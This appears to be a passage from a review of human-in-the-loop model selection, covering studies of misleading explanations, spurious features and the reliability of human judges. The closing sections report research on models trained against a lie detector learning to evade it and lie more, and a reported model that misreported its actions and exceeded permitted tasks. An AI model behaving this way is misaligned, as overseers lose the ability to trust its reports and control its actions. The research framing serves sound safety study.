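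The average ratings look better if the task is to choose between the two networks.

| Type of map | Normal network | Network with matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two types of map, the normal network scores at least 1.5 points higher, even though many participants would not have rejected the other network on its own. With integrated gradients, the other network scores slightly higher, possibly because these maps can show the dog's outline whatever the network relies on. Adebayo and colleagues tested for differences between types of map, not between networks, so this small difference may be noise.

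They also warn that people may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like. Someone who could not tell whether a prediction was right, such as a layperson looking at X-rays, might have to pay more attention to the maps.

### A flat with three bathrooms

A model that people can read in full avoids the problem of unfaithful maps, but readers may still overlook its faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) studied this in four experiments with 3,800 crowdworkers in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model, which adds up a fixed amount for each square foot, each bathroom and so on.

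The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a "clear" model with all its weights, and others saw a "black box" that showed only the input variables and the predicted price. The model used either two variables or eight, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two-variable and eight-variable models to give the same predictions for nearly all the flats in the experiment, so the first four groups differed only in what they saw on the screen.

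Most of the flats were ordinary, but the last one had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and predicted $1.5 million, which was far too high. The two extra bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of that prediction, and anyone who could see the clear model could have worked this out.

People with a clear model stayed closer to the wrong price than people with a black box, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected that seeing the weights would help people catch the mistake. With the clear two-variable model, the average estimate was $1.48 million. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

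People who saw the clear, two-variable model were much better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated every price before they saw a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

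Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the final one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.5 million has a weight of 0.4. On ordinary flats, the clear two-variable model again had no more influence than the eight-variable black box. But this time people with a clear model were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes on unusual flats.

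Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the flat, and that making an estimate first had made them look at it. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a red message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again corrected the price less when there was no message. Both groups corrected it more when they saw the message, and the difference between them disappeared.

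These participants judged single predictions rather than choosing a model. They were also laypeople with only a few minutes for the task, unlike the doctors and researchers who studied the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Still, the experiments show that people can read a model and fail to notice what is wrong with it. Someone choosing between models could therefore miss an unacceptable weight or curve even when it is clearly displayed.

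### Data scientists and the age of 38

Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues reported on how data scientists use two popular tools. One fits additive models and plots their curves. The other is a package for SHAP, which the researchers used to explain an ensemble of decision trees. The models used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

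The researchers altered the data to imitate common problems. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average for the whole dataset, as can happen when someone fills in missing values with the mean. The models then learned a spurious correlation between being 38 and being a high earner.

Eleven data scientists at a large technology company used one of the tools to explore the data and a model, and answered questions about six possible problems. The researchers counted a problem as found if the answer mentioned any confusion, suspicion or need for further tests.

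| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The model's data is from 1994 and may be out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified examples are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under several names | 1 of 11 |

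The first two are general points that a data scientist could make without looking closely at a plot. The participants did much worse on the rest, even though the questions directed them to the relevant variables. They were still confident that they understood the plots, rating their confidence at 5.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

One participant saw that an age of 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP and was satisfied. The test could not have revealed the problem, because it used the same altered ages as the model. Several participants trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used.

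The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the variable names, so that the least important variables appeared most important and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated its readiness for use about as highly as the others did. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicion. Overall, only 18% gave the model a low rating for readiness, and 14% were neutral.

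Some participants invented explanations to justify the model. One found it correct that widowed people were more likely to earn well, since they might have inherited assets, but inherited assets are not earnings. People who can think of a reason for almost any pattern will reject few models. Many others had plots to look at but relied on the model's accuracy figures and their own experience, as people do in ordinary model selection.

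People read the additive models' plots more accurately than SHAP's and found them less tiring. They were also more sceptical of the model than with SHAP when the plots were nonsense. But neither tool changed how ready for use people thought the model was.

### Working without the tools

The 2020 study had no group without explanations. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They gave 119 machine-learning practitioners the same census data, again with the age of 38 and the duplicated education variable, and asked them questions about the data and a model. Of the five groups, two had ready-made plots, from an additive model or from SHAP. Two had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google that let users, for example, change a person's age and see the new prediction. The control group had a standard boosted-tree model and some hints, but had to find or write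 the code for most explanations themselves.

People given ready-made plots took about a fifth as long as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The control group must have spent some of its extra time writing code rather than thinking about the model. The difference in accuracy is more informative, since people did better when they had to decide what to look at and produce it themselves.

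Kaur and colleagues explain the result by satisficing, which means accepting the first answer that seems good enough. They illustrate it with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Suppose the model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and someone asks what change would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare would reverse it, but raising the age to 70 would not, because the passenger would still be in first class. Someone who settles on the age change because older passengers were less likely to survive never finds out that it doesn't work.

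The researchers had hoped interactive tools would encourage people to think harder. People with these tools reported more mental effort and found them less usable, but still gave inaccurate answers. Prior experience with machine learning did not prevent inaccurate answers either, whereas the 2020 survey had found somewhat less over-trust among experienced data scientists. People who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. This is only a correlation, and careful people may simply be more aware of what they don't know.

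### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies on the points most likely to explain their results.

| Study | Participants | Flaw | Models shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, newsgroups | Crowdworkers | Irrelevant words, obvious to anyone | Two, side by side | Most chose the better one |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, huskies | Students of machine learning | Snow, with two revealing mistakes | One | Trust fell from 10 of 27 to 3 |
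| Selvaraju and colleagues | Crowdworkers | None planted | Two, side by side | Preferred the more accurate one |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Mostly with some experience of machine learning | Matching backgrounds, visible in the maps | Five cases, rated separately | Better ratings for the sound network with two of three types of map |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Too much weight on bathrooms | One | Clear model hindered correction in three of four experiments, but not after a warning |
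| Kaur and colleagues, 2020 | Data scientists | Errors in how someone prepared the data | One | Found 2.5 of six problems on average |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2024 | Practitioners | Two of the same errors | One | Less accurate with ready-made plots than without |

Side-by-side comparison may partly explain why people did better in some studies than in others. In both studies where people compared two models, they tended to pick the better one. Someone who sees a single model has to decide how much strangeness is acceptable, and participants in the other studies were often lenient. People comparing two models only need to notice which one is stranger. This explanation remains a guess, because none of these experiments showed the same models singly to one group and in pairs to another.

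How easily people can recognise the flaw probably matters more. A layperson can see that grass, snow and the word "Posting" are irrelevant. A jump at age 38 is just as visible on a plot, but it looks wrong only to someone who asks why 38-year-olds should differ from 37-year-olds. Age is also a sensible variable for predicting income, so a list of the most important variables would not reveal the flaw.

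Knowing what to look for is the factor with the best evidence, because two studies varied it directly. The message about bathrooms and bedrooms helped people correct the price. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and also saw a test for the shortcut the network used rejected the spurious network. In both cases, people had help finding the problem.

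Expertise in machine learning seems to matter less than one might expect. Crowdworkers chose the better newsgroup classifier, while professionals overlooked the altered ages, but the tasks were too different to show that laypeople are better judges. Knowing the subject may be more useful than knowing how models work, but none of the seven studies tested this, for example by asking radiologists to choose between models for X-rays.

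Finally, people judge models by their predictions when they can. In the dog study, wrong labels revealed three of the four faulty cases. This is sensible, but it fails when human-in-the-loop selection is needed, because all the candidates then give mostly correct answers on the available data. People must rely on the explanations alone, and the census studies suggest that many will find a reason to accept what they see.

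## What makes a feature spurious, and who decides

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the flaw themselves, so they knew which verdict was right. Someone choosing a model for real use has no known right answer to check against and must first decide which features are acceptable.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, for example because it arose by chance or because a third factor causes both variables. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word this way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviews 287 papers and records the reasons given in each for objecting to certain correlations. Only 12 relied on causation. The rest mostly relied on one or more of four other reasons, and Bell and Wang find a problem with each of the four.

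- **The correlation doesn't hold on new data (126 papers).** No useful rule holds on every possible dataset, so researchers have to say which new data they mean, and they seldom do.
- **It is irrelevant to the task (104 papers).** This depends on how someone has defined the task. One ImageNet photograph shows a man proudly holding a fish, and its only label is "tench". By that label the man is irrelevant, though he would probably disagree.
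- **It is harmful (80 papers).** A harmful correlation can be real and stable. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, but a filter that relies on this will also block harmless posts that mention them.
- **A person would not use it (53 papers).** Most research on human vision comes from a few Western societies, and some findings differ elsewhere. Developers also often want a model that does better than people.

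The causal definition would not settle which features count as spurious either. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness doesn't cause tides, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model could still use it to predict tides fairly well.

### One chest drain, several verdicts

The drains that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung show how these meanings can conflict. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. Its AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had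 a drain.

Such a shortcut might fail at another hospital. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the public collection CheXpert and tested them on both CheXpert and a second collection, NIH-CXR14. The table gives the AUC for the largest training set. None of the comparison images without a collapsed lung showed a drain.

| Collapsed lungs in the test | CheXpert | NIH-CXR14 |
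|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| Half with a drain | 81.0% | 74.4% |
| None with a drain | 76.7% | 65.5% |

A network that looked only for drains would score 100% in the first row and 50% in the last, so these networks relied only partly on drains. But the advantage of a drain in the picture grew from 8 points to almost 16 in the new collection. The drain apparently remained a good clue there, while the other signs the networks had learned became less reliable. Other models can depend on drains much less. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports that classifiers built on MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without on NIH-CXR14.

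Suppose a hospital wants a network to find collapsed lungs in newly arrived patients. The four meanings of "spurious" then give different verdicts on the drain:

| Test | Verdict on the drain |
|---|---|
| Does it hold on new data? | Yes at another hospital, no for patients whom nobody has treated yet |
| Is it relevant to the task? | No, because the drain appears only after a doctor has found the problem |
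| Would a person use it? | Arguably yes, since a radiologist who sees a drain knows what it probably means |
| Is it harmful? | Yes, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign |

If a researcher instead wants to find past cases in an archive, the drain is relevant, and relying on it does little harm. The network and the images are the same in both cases, so whoever decides what the model is for has to judge whether the drain is spurious. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that developers and intended users should each define their own tests, because the two groups care about different failures.

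### Learning from labels that look wrong

Human-in-the-loop selection relies heavily on the human standard, because people can't easily approve features that mean nothing to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) showed that image networks also use features that people cannot perceive but that predict the correct label on new photographs.

Their starting point was the adversarial example, an image with changes too slight for people to notice that make a network misclassify it. Many researchers had treated such errors as malfunctions. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the changes alter features that are useful but fragile. If the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and a feature $f$ assigns a number to each image $x$, the feature is useful when

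$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

and robust when it remains useful after the worst permitted small change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. To find out whether such features are enough to classify images, the researchers took four steps:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
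2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies the picture as a cat.
3. Label the picture "cat", although anyone can see that it shows a dog.
4. Train a new network only on pictures like this, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
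| Same swap for the whole class, such as every dog to "cat" | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking because the visible features there point to the wrong answer, so a network that had learned what dogs look like would have labeled every dog in the test a cat.

The altered pixels came from a network trained on correct labels, so that network's knowledge probably leaked into the pictures. This is one objection, but in the last row only features that people can't see could have carried that knowledge.

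Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, an explanation cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. Someone who insists on meaningful explanations might therefore choose a model that still relies on these features but whose explanation leaves them out.

Later papers disagree about what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are tied to things people recognise, such as small details of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, and argues that if they are as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots of one particular network rather than features of the data.

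### Real patterns and artefacts

A predictive feature that people can't perceive could be a real pattern in the data, random noise, or an artefact, which is a regular, repeatable pattern that the measuring instrument produces as it interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect might conclude that the horn itself has changed. Weather forecasters understand the effect and use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

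Another example is the overshoot that appears when a signal with sudden jumps is approximated by a sum of smooth waves. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot shows accurately where the signal jumps but gives the wrong height. It could help someone measure the rhythm of a recorded heartbeat, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake. An artefact can therefore be useful for one purpose and misleading for another, and people need to know its origin to tell which.

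On this view, people are not justified in discarding all strange features or in trusting them all. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that evolution has shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. That gives people some reason to trust familiar features, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar ones are useless. Many birds, for example, see real colour differences in plumage that people can't. Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow the everyday sense of similarity.

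One practical way to look for artefacts is to train very different kinds of model on the same data, because a feature that all of them learn is less likely to be a by-product of one design. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network, which suggests that different networks pick up similar invisible features from the data.

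But this comparison cannot distinguish sound features from shortcuts. For example, the metal token in a hospital's X-rays is a real pattern in the data, and simplicity bias can lead many different networks to rely on it.

### Race in an X-ray

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists can't easily do this, and nobody knows of a reliable visual sign. On chest X-rays from collections not used in training, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. On mammograms, the AUC was 0.82 for single images and 0.84 for a patient's whole set.

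The obvious explanations did not account for this. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61. When the researchers removed bone density information from the chest X-rays, the networks still reached at least 0.94. Information the networks could use was present in all regions of the image and in both coarse and fine detail, so an attribution map would probably not highlight any particular spot.

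Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, left its internal features unchanged and trained only a new final layer to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. The features learned for detecting disease therefore contained information about race, though this doesn't show that the network used that information to detect disease. If such a network misdiagnosed all Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the same images. A hospital could discover the problem by using patient records to compare error rates by race.

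An invisible feature can also be medically useful. Banerjee and colleagues mention earlier networks that predicted high blood pressure and smoking from retinal scans, where doctors would not normally expect to see signs of either. Suppose two candidate models predict heart disease, one partly from invisible signs of race and the other from invisible signs of high blood pressure. Their explanations could look equally meaningless, even though a doctor who knew what the signs were would probably accept only the second model.

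### The cost of caution

There is still a good reason to reject features that nobody understands, even if doing so reduces accuracy. People know why drains appear on X-rays, so they can predict that a model relying on drains will miss untreated patients. They don't know what keeps an unexplained feature correlated with the label, so they can't predict when a model relying on it will fail.

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) measured this loss for features that people do understand. In one experiment, a network had to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. One version also received a separate input indicating whether the person was wearing earrings.

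| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the note | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Removing the note lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point but raised it by up to 26 points in the two groups that broke the pattern. Overall accuracy fell by similar amounts in two other experiments, from 92.7% to 92.1% on pairs of handwritten digits and from 90.1% to 89.0% on toxic comments.

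It may seem odd that removing a spurious feature costs anything when the remaining features fully determine the answer. Khani and Liang explain it with a small linear model. Suppose the true rule is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and a spurious feature happens to equal $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Training prefers small weights. Without $s$, the model learns $\hat{y} = 2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$. With $s$, it can fit the example using two weights of 1:

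$$\hat{y} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

Using the spurious feature $s$ gives $z_2$ an implicit weight, even though the training data did not cover $z_2$. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, that weight is close to the true weight of 2, so removing $s$ makes the model worse. If $\alpha$ is −1, that weight is worse than ignoring $z_2$, so removing $s$ helps.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang withheld hair colour from the lipstick network, its accuracy with the worst-case earrings note fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. A person who rejects a model for one bad feature should therefore check what its replacement uses instead.

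Developers can avoid part of the accuracy loss from removing a spurious feature. Khani and Liang used a network that had the feature to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then trained a second network on those labels without the feature. This recovered all the lost accuracy on the digits and about 70% of it on the celebrity photographs. The loss on the digits also shrank as the amount of training data grew, and most of these experiments used only 1,000 labelled examples.

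These figures don't directly estimate what people lose by rejecting features they don't understand. That loss can be larger, as it was for the pneumonia researchers who gave up their neural networks for logistic regression. A person who chooses only among models with nearly equal scores can lose little on familiar data, but the rejected model might still have done better on new data.

### Two ways to be wrong

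A judge can accept a shortcut because it looks familiar, as many data scientists did with the altered ages, or reject a sound feature because it looks strange. Let $G$ be the accuracy gained by using a feature while its correlation holds, and $L$ the accuracy lost if it breaks. Using the feature pays on average only if the probability $p$ that it breaks satisfies

$$p < \frac{G}{G + L}$$

In Khani and Liang's experiment with digits, the spurious feature was the label of a second digit, which matched the first digit's label 90% of the time. Using it raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Based on their figures for each group, the network using it would be about 9.5 points less accurate than the one without it if the labels matched only 10% of the time, as they would by chance. The feature is therefore worth using only if the chance of the match rate falling that far is below about 6%.

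This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Accepting a shortcut is worse when its failures fall on the people who most need a correct answer, such as patients with untreated collapsed lungs. It is also worse when the model will operate under conditions its data did not cover, or when nobody will learn of the mistakes for years.

Rejecting a sound feature is worse when existing methods are poor, the gain is large and someone can check each prediction before acting on it. If a network predicts from a retinal scan that a patient has high blood pressure, a nurse can measure it within minutes, so using an unexplained feature carries little risk as long as patients the network doesn't flag still get their usual checks. Rejecting a sound feature is also harder to notice, because nobody records the mistakes that an unused model would have prevented.

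## Turning human verdicts into a choice of model

Judges make both kinds of mistake and seldom have time to inspect every candidate, so someone has to decide which candidates they see and how far to trust their verdicts. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) had a computer pick each model that people inspected, based on their responses to earlier ones.

### Finding the model that people follow fastest

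Lage and colleagues wanted a model that is both accurate and easy for people to understand. They describe this as a search for the model $M$ that maximises

$$p(X \mid M)\,p(M)$$

The likelihood $p(X \mid M)$ measures how well the model fits the data $X$, and a computer can calculate it cheaply. The prior $p(M)$ measures how interpretable the model is, and finding it for a single model takes a study with people. The procedure therefore leaves as much as possible to the computer:

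1. Train many varied models and keep the accurate ones. The likelihood is

$$p(X \mid M) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-C \cdot \text{SILF}(1 - \text{accuracy}(X, M))}$$

where SILF is a penalty that stays at zero until the error rate passes a tolerated level, $C$ sets the weight of the penalty and $Z$ is a constant. Above the accuracy threshold, further accuracy counts for nothing.

2. Show people one model, in the form of a decision tree, and time how long they take to work out its prediction for an input $x$. If $\bar{t}(x, M)$ is their mean time and $t_{\max}$ is a cap, the human-interpretability score is

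$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \max\big(0,\; t_{\max} - \bar{t}(x, M)\big)$$

With a cap of 60 seconds, a prediction that takes people 25 seconds to work out scores 35.

3. Average the score over a small sample of inputs:

$$p(M) \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{HIS}(x_n, M)$$

4. Estimate the response times for all the other models with a Gaussian process. This statistical method predicts a value for an untested model from the tested models that resemble it, and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. Two trees resemble each other if the same features are important in both.

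5. Test the model with the lowest value of

$$\mu(M) - \kappa\,\sigma(M)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted response time, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty and $\kappa$ is 1. Then return to step 2.

The last rule favours models with low predicted times and models with high uncertainty. Suppose one tree has a predicted time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has a predicted time of 24 seconds with an uncertainty of 8. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 18 for the first and 16 for the second, so people see the second tree next.

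Nobody can trace a neural network's calculation by hand, so the procedure fits a small decision tree to the network's outputs near each input, much as LIME fits a linear model. If the output is nearly constant near an input, there is nothing to explain, so that input gets the top score without human review.

| Dataset | Candidates | Accuracy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 500 decision trees | 90% |
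| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 500 decision trees | 95% |
| Census, income above $50,000 | 500 decision trees | 80% |
| Forest, type of tree cover | 250 neural networks | 75% |

The best trees reached 100% on the mushroom data and 83% on the census data, so the thresholds were five and three percentage points lower, respectively.

Before involving people, Lage and colleagues ran simulations that used a property of the trees, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, as a proxy for human response time. The best model by one property could rank far lower by another. Measuring the right property on a few inputs could work better than measuring the wrong one accurately, which supports asking people even if their answers are noisy. Over ten rounds, the search also found better models than picking ten at random.

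The study with people covered only the mushroom and census trees. The participants were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, seven for the census and nine for the mushrooms. In each of ten rounds, they answered eight questions about one tree. Response times fell as the rounds went on. Practice explains little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times sped up by only about two seconds. The search ended with small, short-path trees for the mushrooms and trees that use few features for the census. With so few participants, none of the differences were statistically significant.

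Lage and colleagues had hoped to use crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker would have seen only one model, because it is hard to bring the same workers back for every round. In a pilot, 33 people took a mean of 31.6 seconds per question with a tree of medium path length, and 24 others took 30.9 seconds with a tree of long paths. The standard errors, about 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, were too large to establish which tree was easier, and the medians were in the opposite order (26.9 and 30.3 seconds). A full run with samples of this size would have cost around $1,000. The researchers gave up on crowdworkers and had a small group see every model, which greatly reduced the variance.

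### Fast models can still use shortcuts

A short response time shows that people can follow a model, but the model may still not use the intended rule. People can apply the rule "answer cow if the ground is green" very quickly, while a decision tree that recognised cows by their shape would take longer to follow. This score would therefore favour the shortcut, as simplicity bias already does during training.

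Lage and colleagues chose speed because it is a reasonable measure when nobody has yet decided what people will use the model for. They point out that another task, such as detecting the model's errors, could replace it. One could also replace the times with verdicts and keep the rest of the procedure. If a doctor rejected a tree because it relied heavily on asthma, the Gaussian process would predict that she would reject other trees that do the same. But it compares trees only by the importance of their features, so it could rate two trees as nearly identical if they relied equally on age, even if only one treated 38-year-olds differently.

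People may also disagree about which model is clearest. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, trained 92 additive models of similar accuracy to predict demand for shared bicycles. They split 108 participants into two groups, and for one group a program learned from each person's responses which kind of model to show next. Different people in this group ended up with different models, but the group did not understand its models significantly better than the group without personalised models. A hospital that must use one model for everybody therefore probably loses little clarity by ignoring personal taste.

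### The chance that an accepted model is sound

Call a candidate sound if it follows the intended rule closely enough for its task. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are sound, $s$ the chance that a judge accepts a sound candidate, and $a$ the chance that the judge accepts an unsound one. Of all candidates, a share $ps$ is sound and accepted, and a share $(1-p)a$ is unsound and accepted. The chance that an accepted candidate is sound is therefore

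$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)a}$$

Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are sound and the judge is right 90% of the time. The judge accepts 9 of the 10 sound candidates and 9 of the 90 unsound ones, so an accepted candidate has a 50% chance of being sound. A judge who is right 70% of the time accepts 7 sound candidates and 27 unsound ones, which lowers that chance to about 21%. Given how people did in the experiments on shortcuts, the second judge seems more realistic, although few of those experiments measured both kinds of error.

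Asking several people helps if they make mistakes independently. The table assumes that 10% of candidates are sound and that a candidate needs every judge's approval.

| Judges | Candidates accepted | Chance that an accepted one is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One, right 90% of the time | 18% | 50% |
| One, right 70% of the time | 34% | 21% |
| Two, each right 70% of the time | 13% | 38% |
| Three, each right 70% of the time | 6% | 59% |

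However, adding judges also increases the share of sound candidates they reject. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time reject 51% of sound candidates, and three reject 66%. With three judges, a developer needs about 17 candidates for each one that passes.

Written as odds, the formula becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{a}$$

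so only the ratio of $s$ to $a$ matters for trusting an acceptance. A strict judge who accepts just half of the sound candidates but only 5% of the unsound ones has a ratio of 10, slightly better than the ratio of 9 for the judge who is right 90% of the time. Strictness is therefore a good policy when new candidates are cheap. Improving the pool can help even more. If diverse training produced two candidates and one of them was sound, the judge who is right 70% of the time would raise the chance from 50% to 70%, instead of from 10% to 21%.

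### Judges with the same blind spot

Two people who look at the same misleading attribution map tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 30% of the unsound candidates rely on a blurred background that no judge can recognise. The judges accept all of these and reject every other unsound candidate. Each judge still accepts 30% of the unsound candidates and wrongly rejects 30% of the sound ones, and the judges' wrong rejections are still independent of each other.

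A second judge now makes things worse. All the unsound candidates that got past the first judge also get past the second, but some of the sound ones do not. The chance that a candidate approved by both is sound falls from 21% to about 15%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7^2}{0.1 \times 0.7^2 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.15$$

A majority vote among many judges would avoid the wrongful rejections, but the chance would still not exceed 27%, because the blurred backgrounds always pass. Exceeding 27% requires a different kind of evidence, such as a test on edited images, which might fail on different candidates than the maps do.

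### Selecting with a detector and training against it

The formula assumes that nobody has used the judge's verdicts to train the candidates. In 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that whether this is true makes a large difference when developers test for misaligned AI systems, whose aims differ from those their developers intended. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 forum post on whether to train models on signs of misbehaviour in their written reasoning, summarises his argument.

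Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. However, a misaligned model could pass after a tiny change to its weights. If the developer tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, by the same arithmetic as for the judge who is right 90% of the time.

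If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%, because training can find the tiny change that lets the misaligned models pass too. He treats the 50% as a mathematical consequence of the example but the 10% as only a likely guess, since it depends on the path training takes. The results of Dembinsky and colleagues suggest something similar for shortcuts, because training on input gradients improved the networks' maps much more than their accuracy.

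MacDermott concedes that selection achieves little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

A published response to MacDermott objects that training on a test can also change how many models are aligned. In the odds formula, such training may lower $s/a$ but raise $p$. Suppose it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless. A model that passes would then have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% in MacDermott's example. The response adds that discarding models is expensive. Only 18% of models pass in MacDermott's example, so a developer has to train five or six for each one that does, and few could afford that for the largest models.

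The disagreement is partly empirical, and the 2026 post describes relevant experiments by FAR, an AI safety research organisation. FAR trained language models on human preferences in a setting where people preferred a lie if a lie detector had missed it. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, one common training method produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the models close to their honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. So training against a detector can work, but if the detector is weak, the model can learn to hide what the developer wanted to remove.

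A developer with several detectors can train on some and keep the others for the final choice, as the post recommends. This helps only if the reserved detectors fail on different models from the training detectors. For image networks, two kinds of gradient map would probably be too similar to help.

### Retraining until a model passes

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. These tests examined behaviour rather than internal features, but they raise the same question of how much anyone can trust the model that eventually passes.

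Repeated attempts alone do no harm if each attempt is a fresh draw from the same distribution and the judges' errors are independent. A model that passes on the fiftieth attempt is then as likely to be sound as one that passes on the first.

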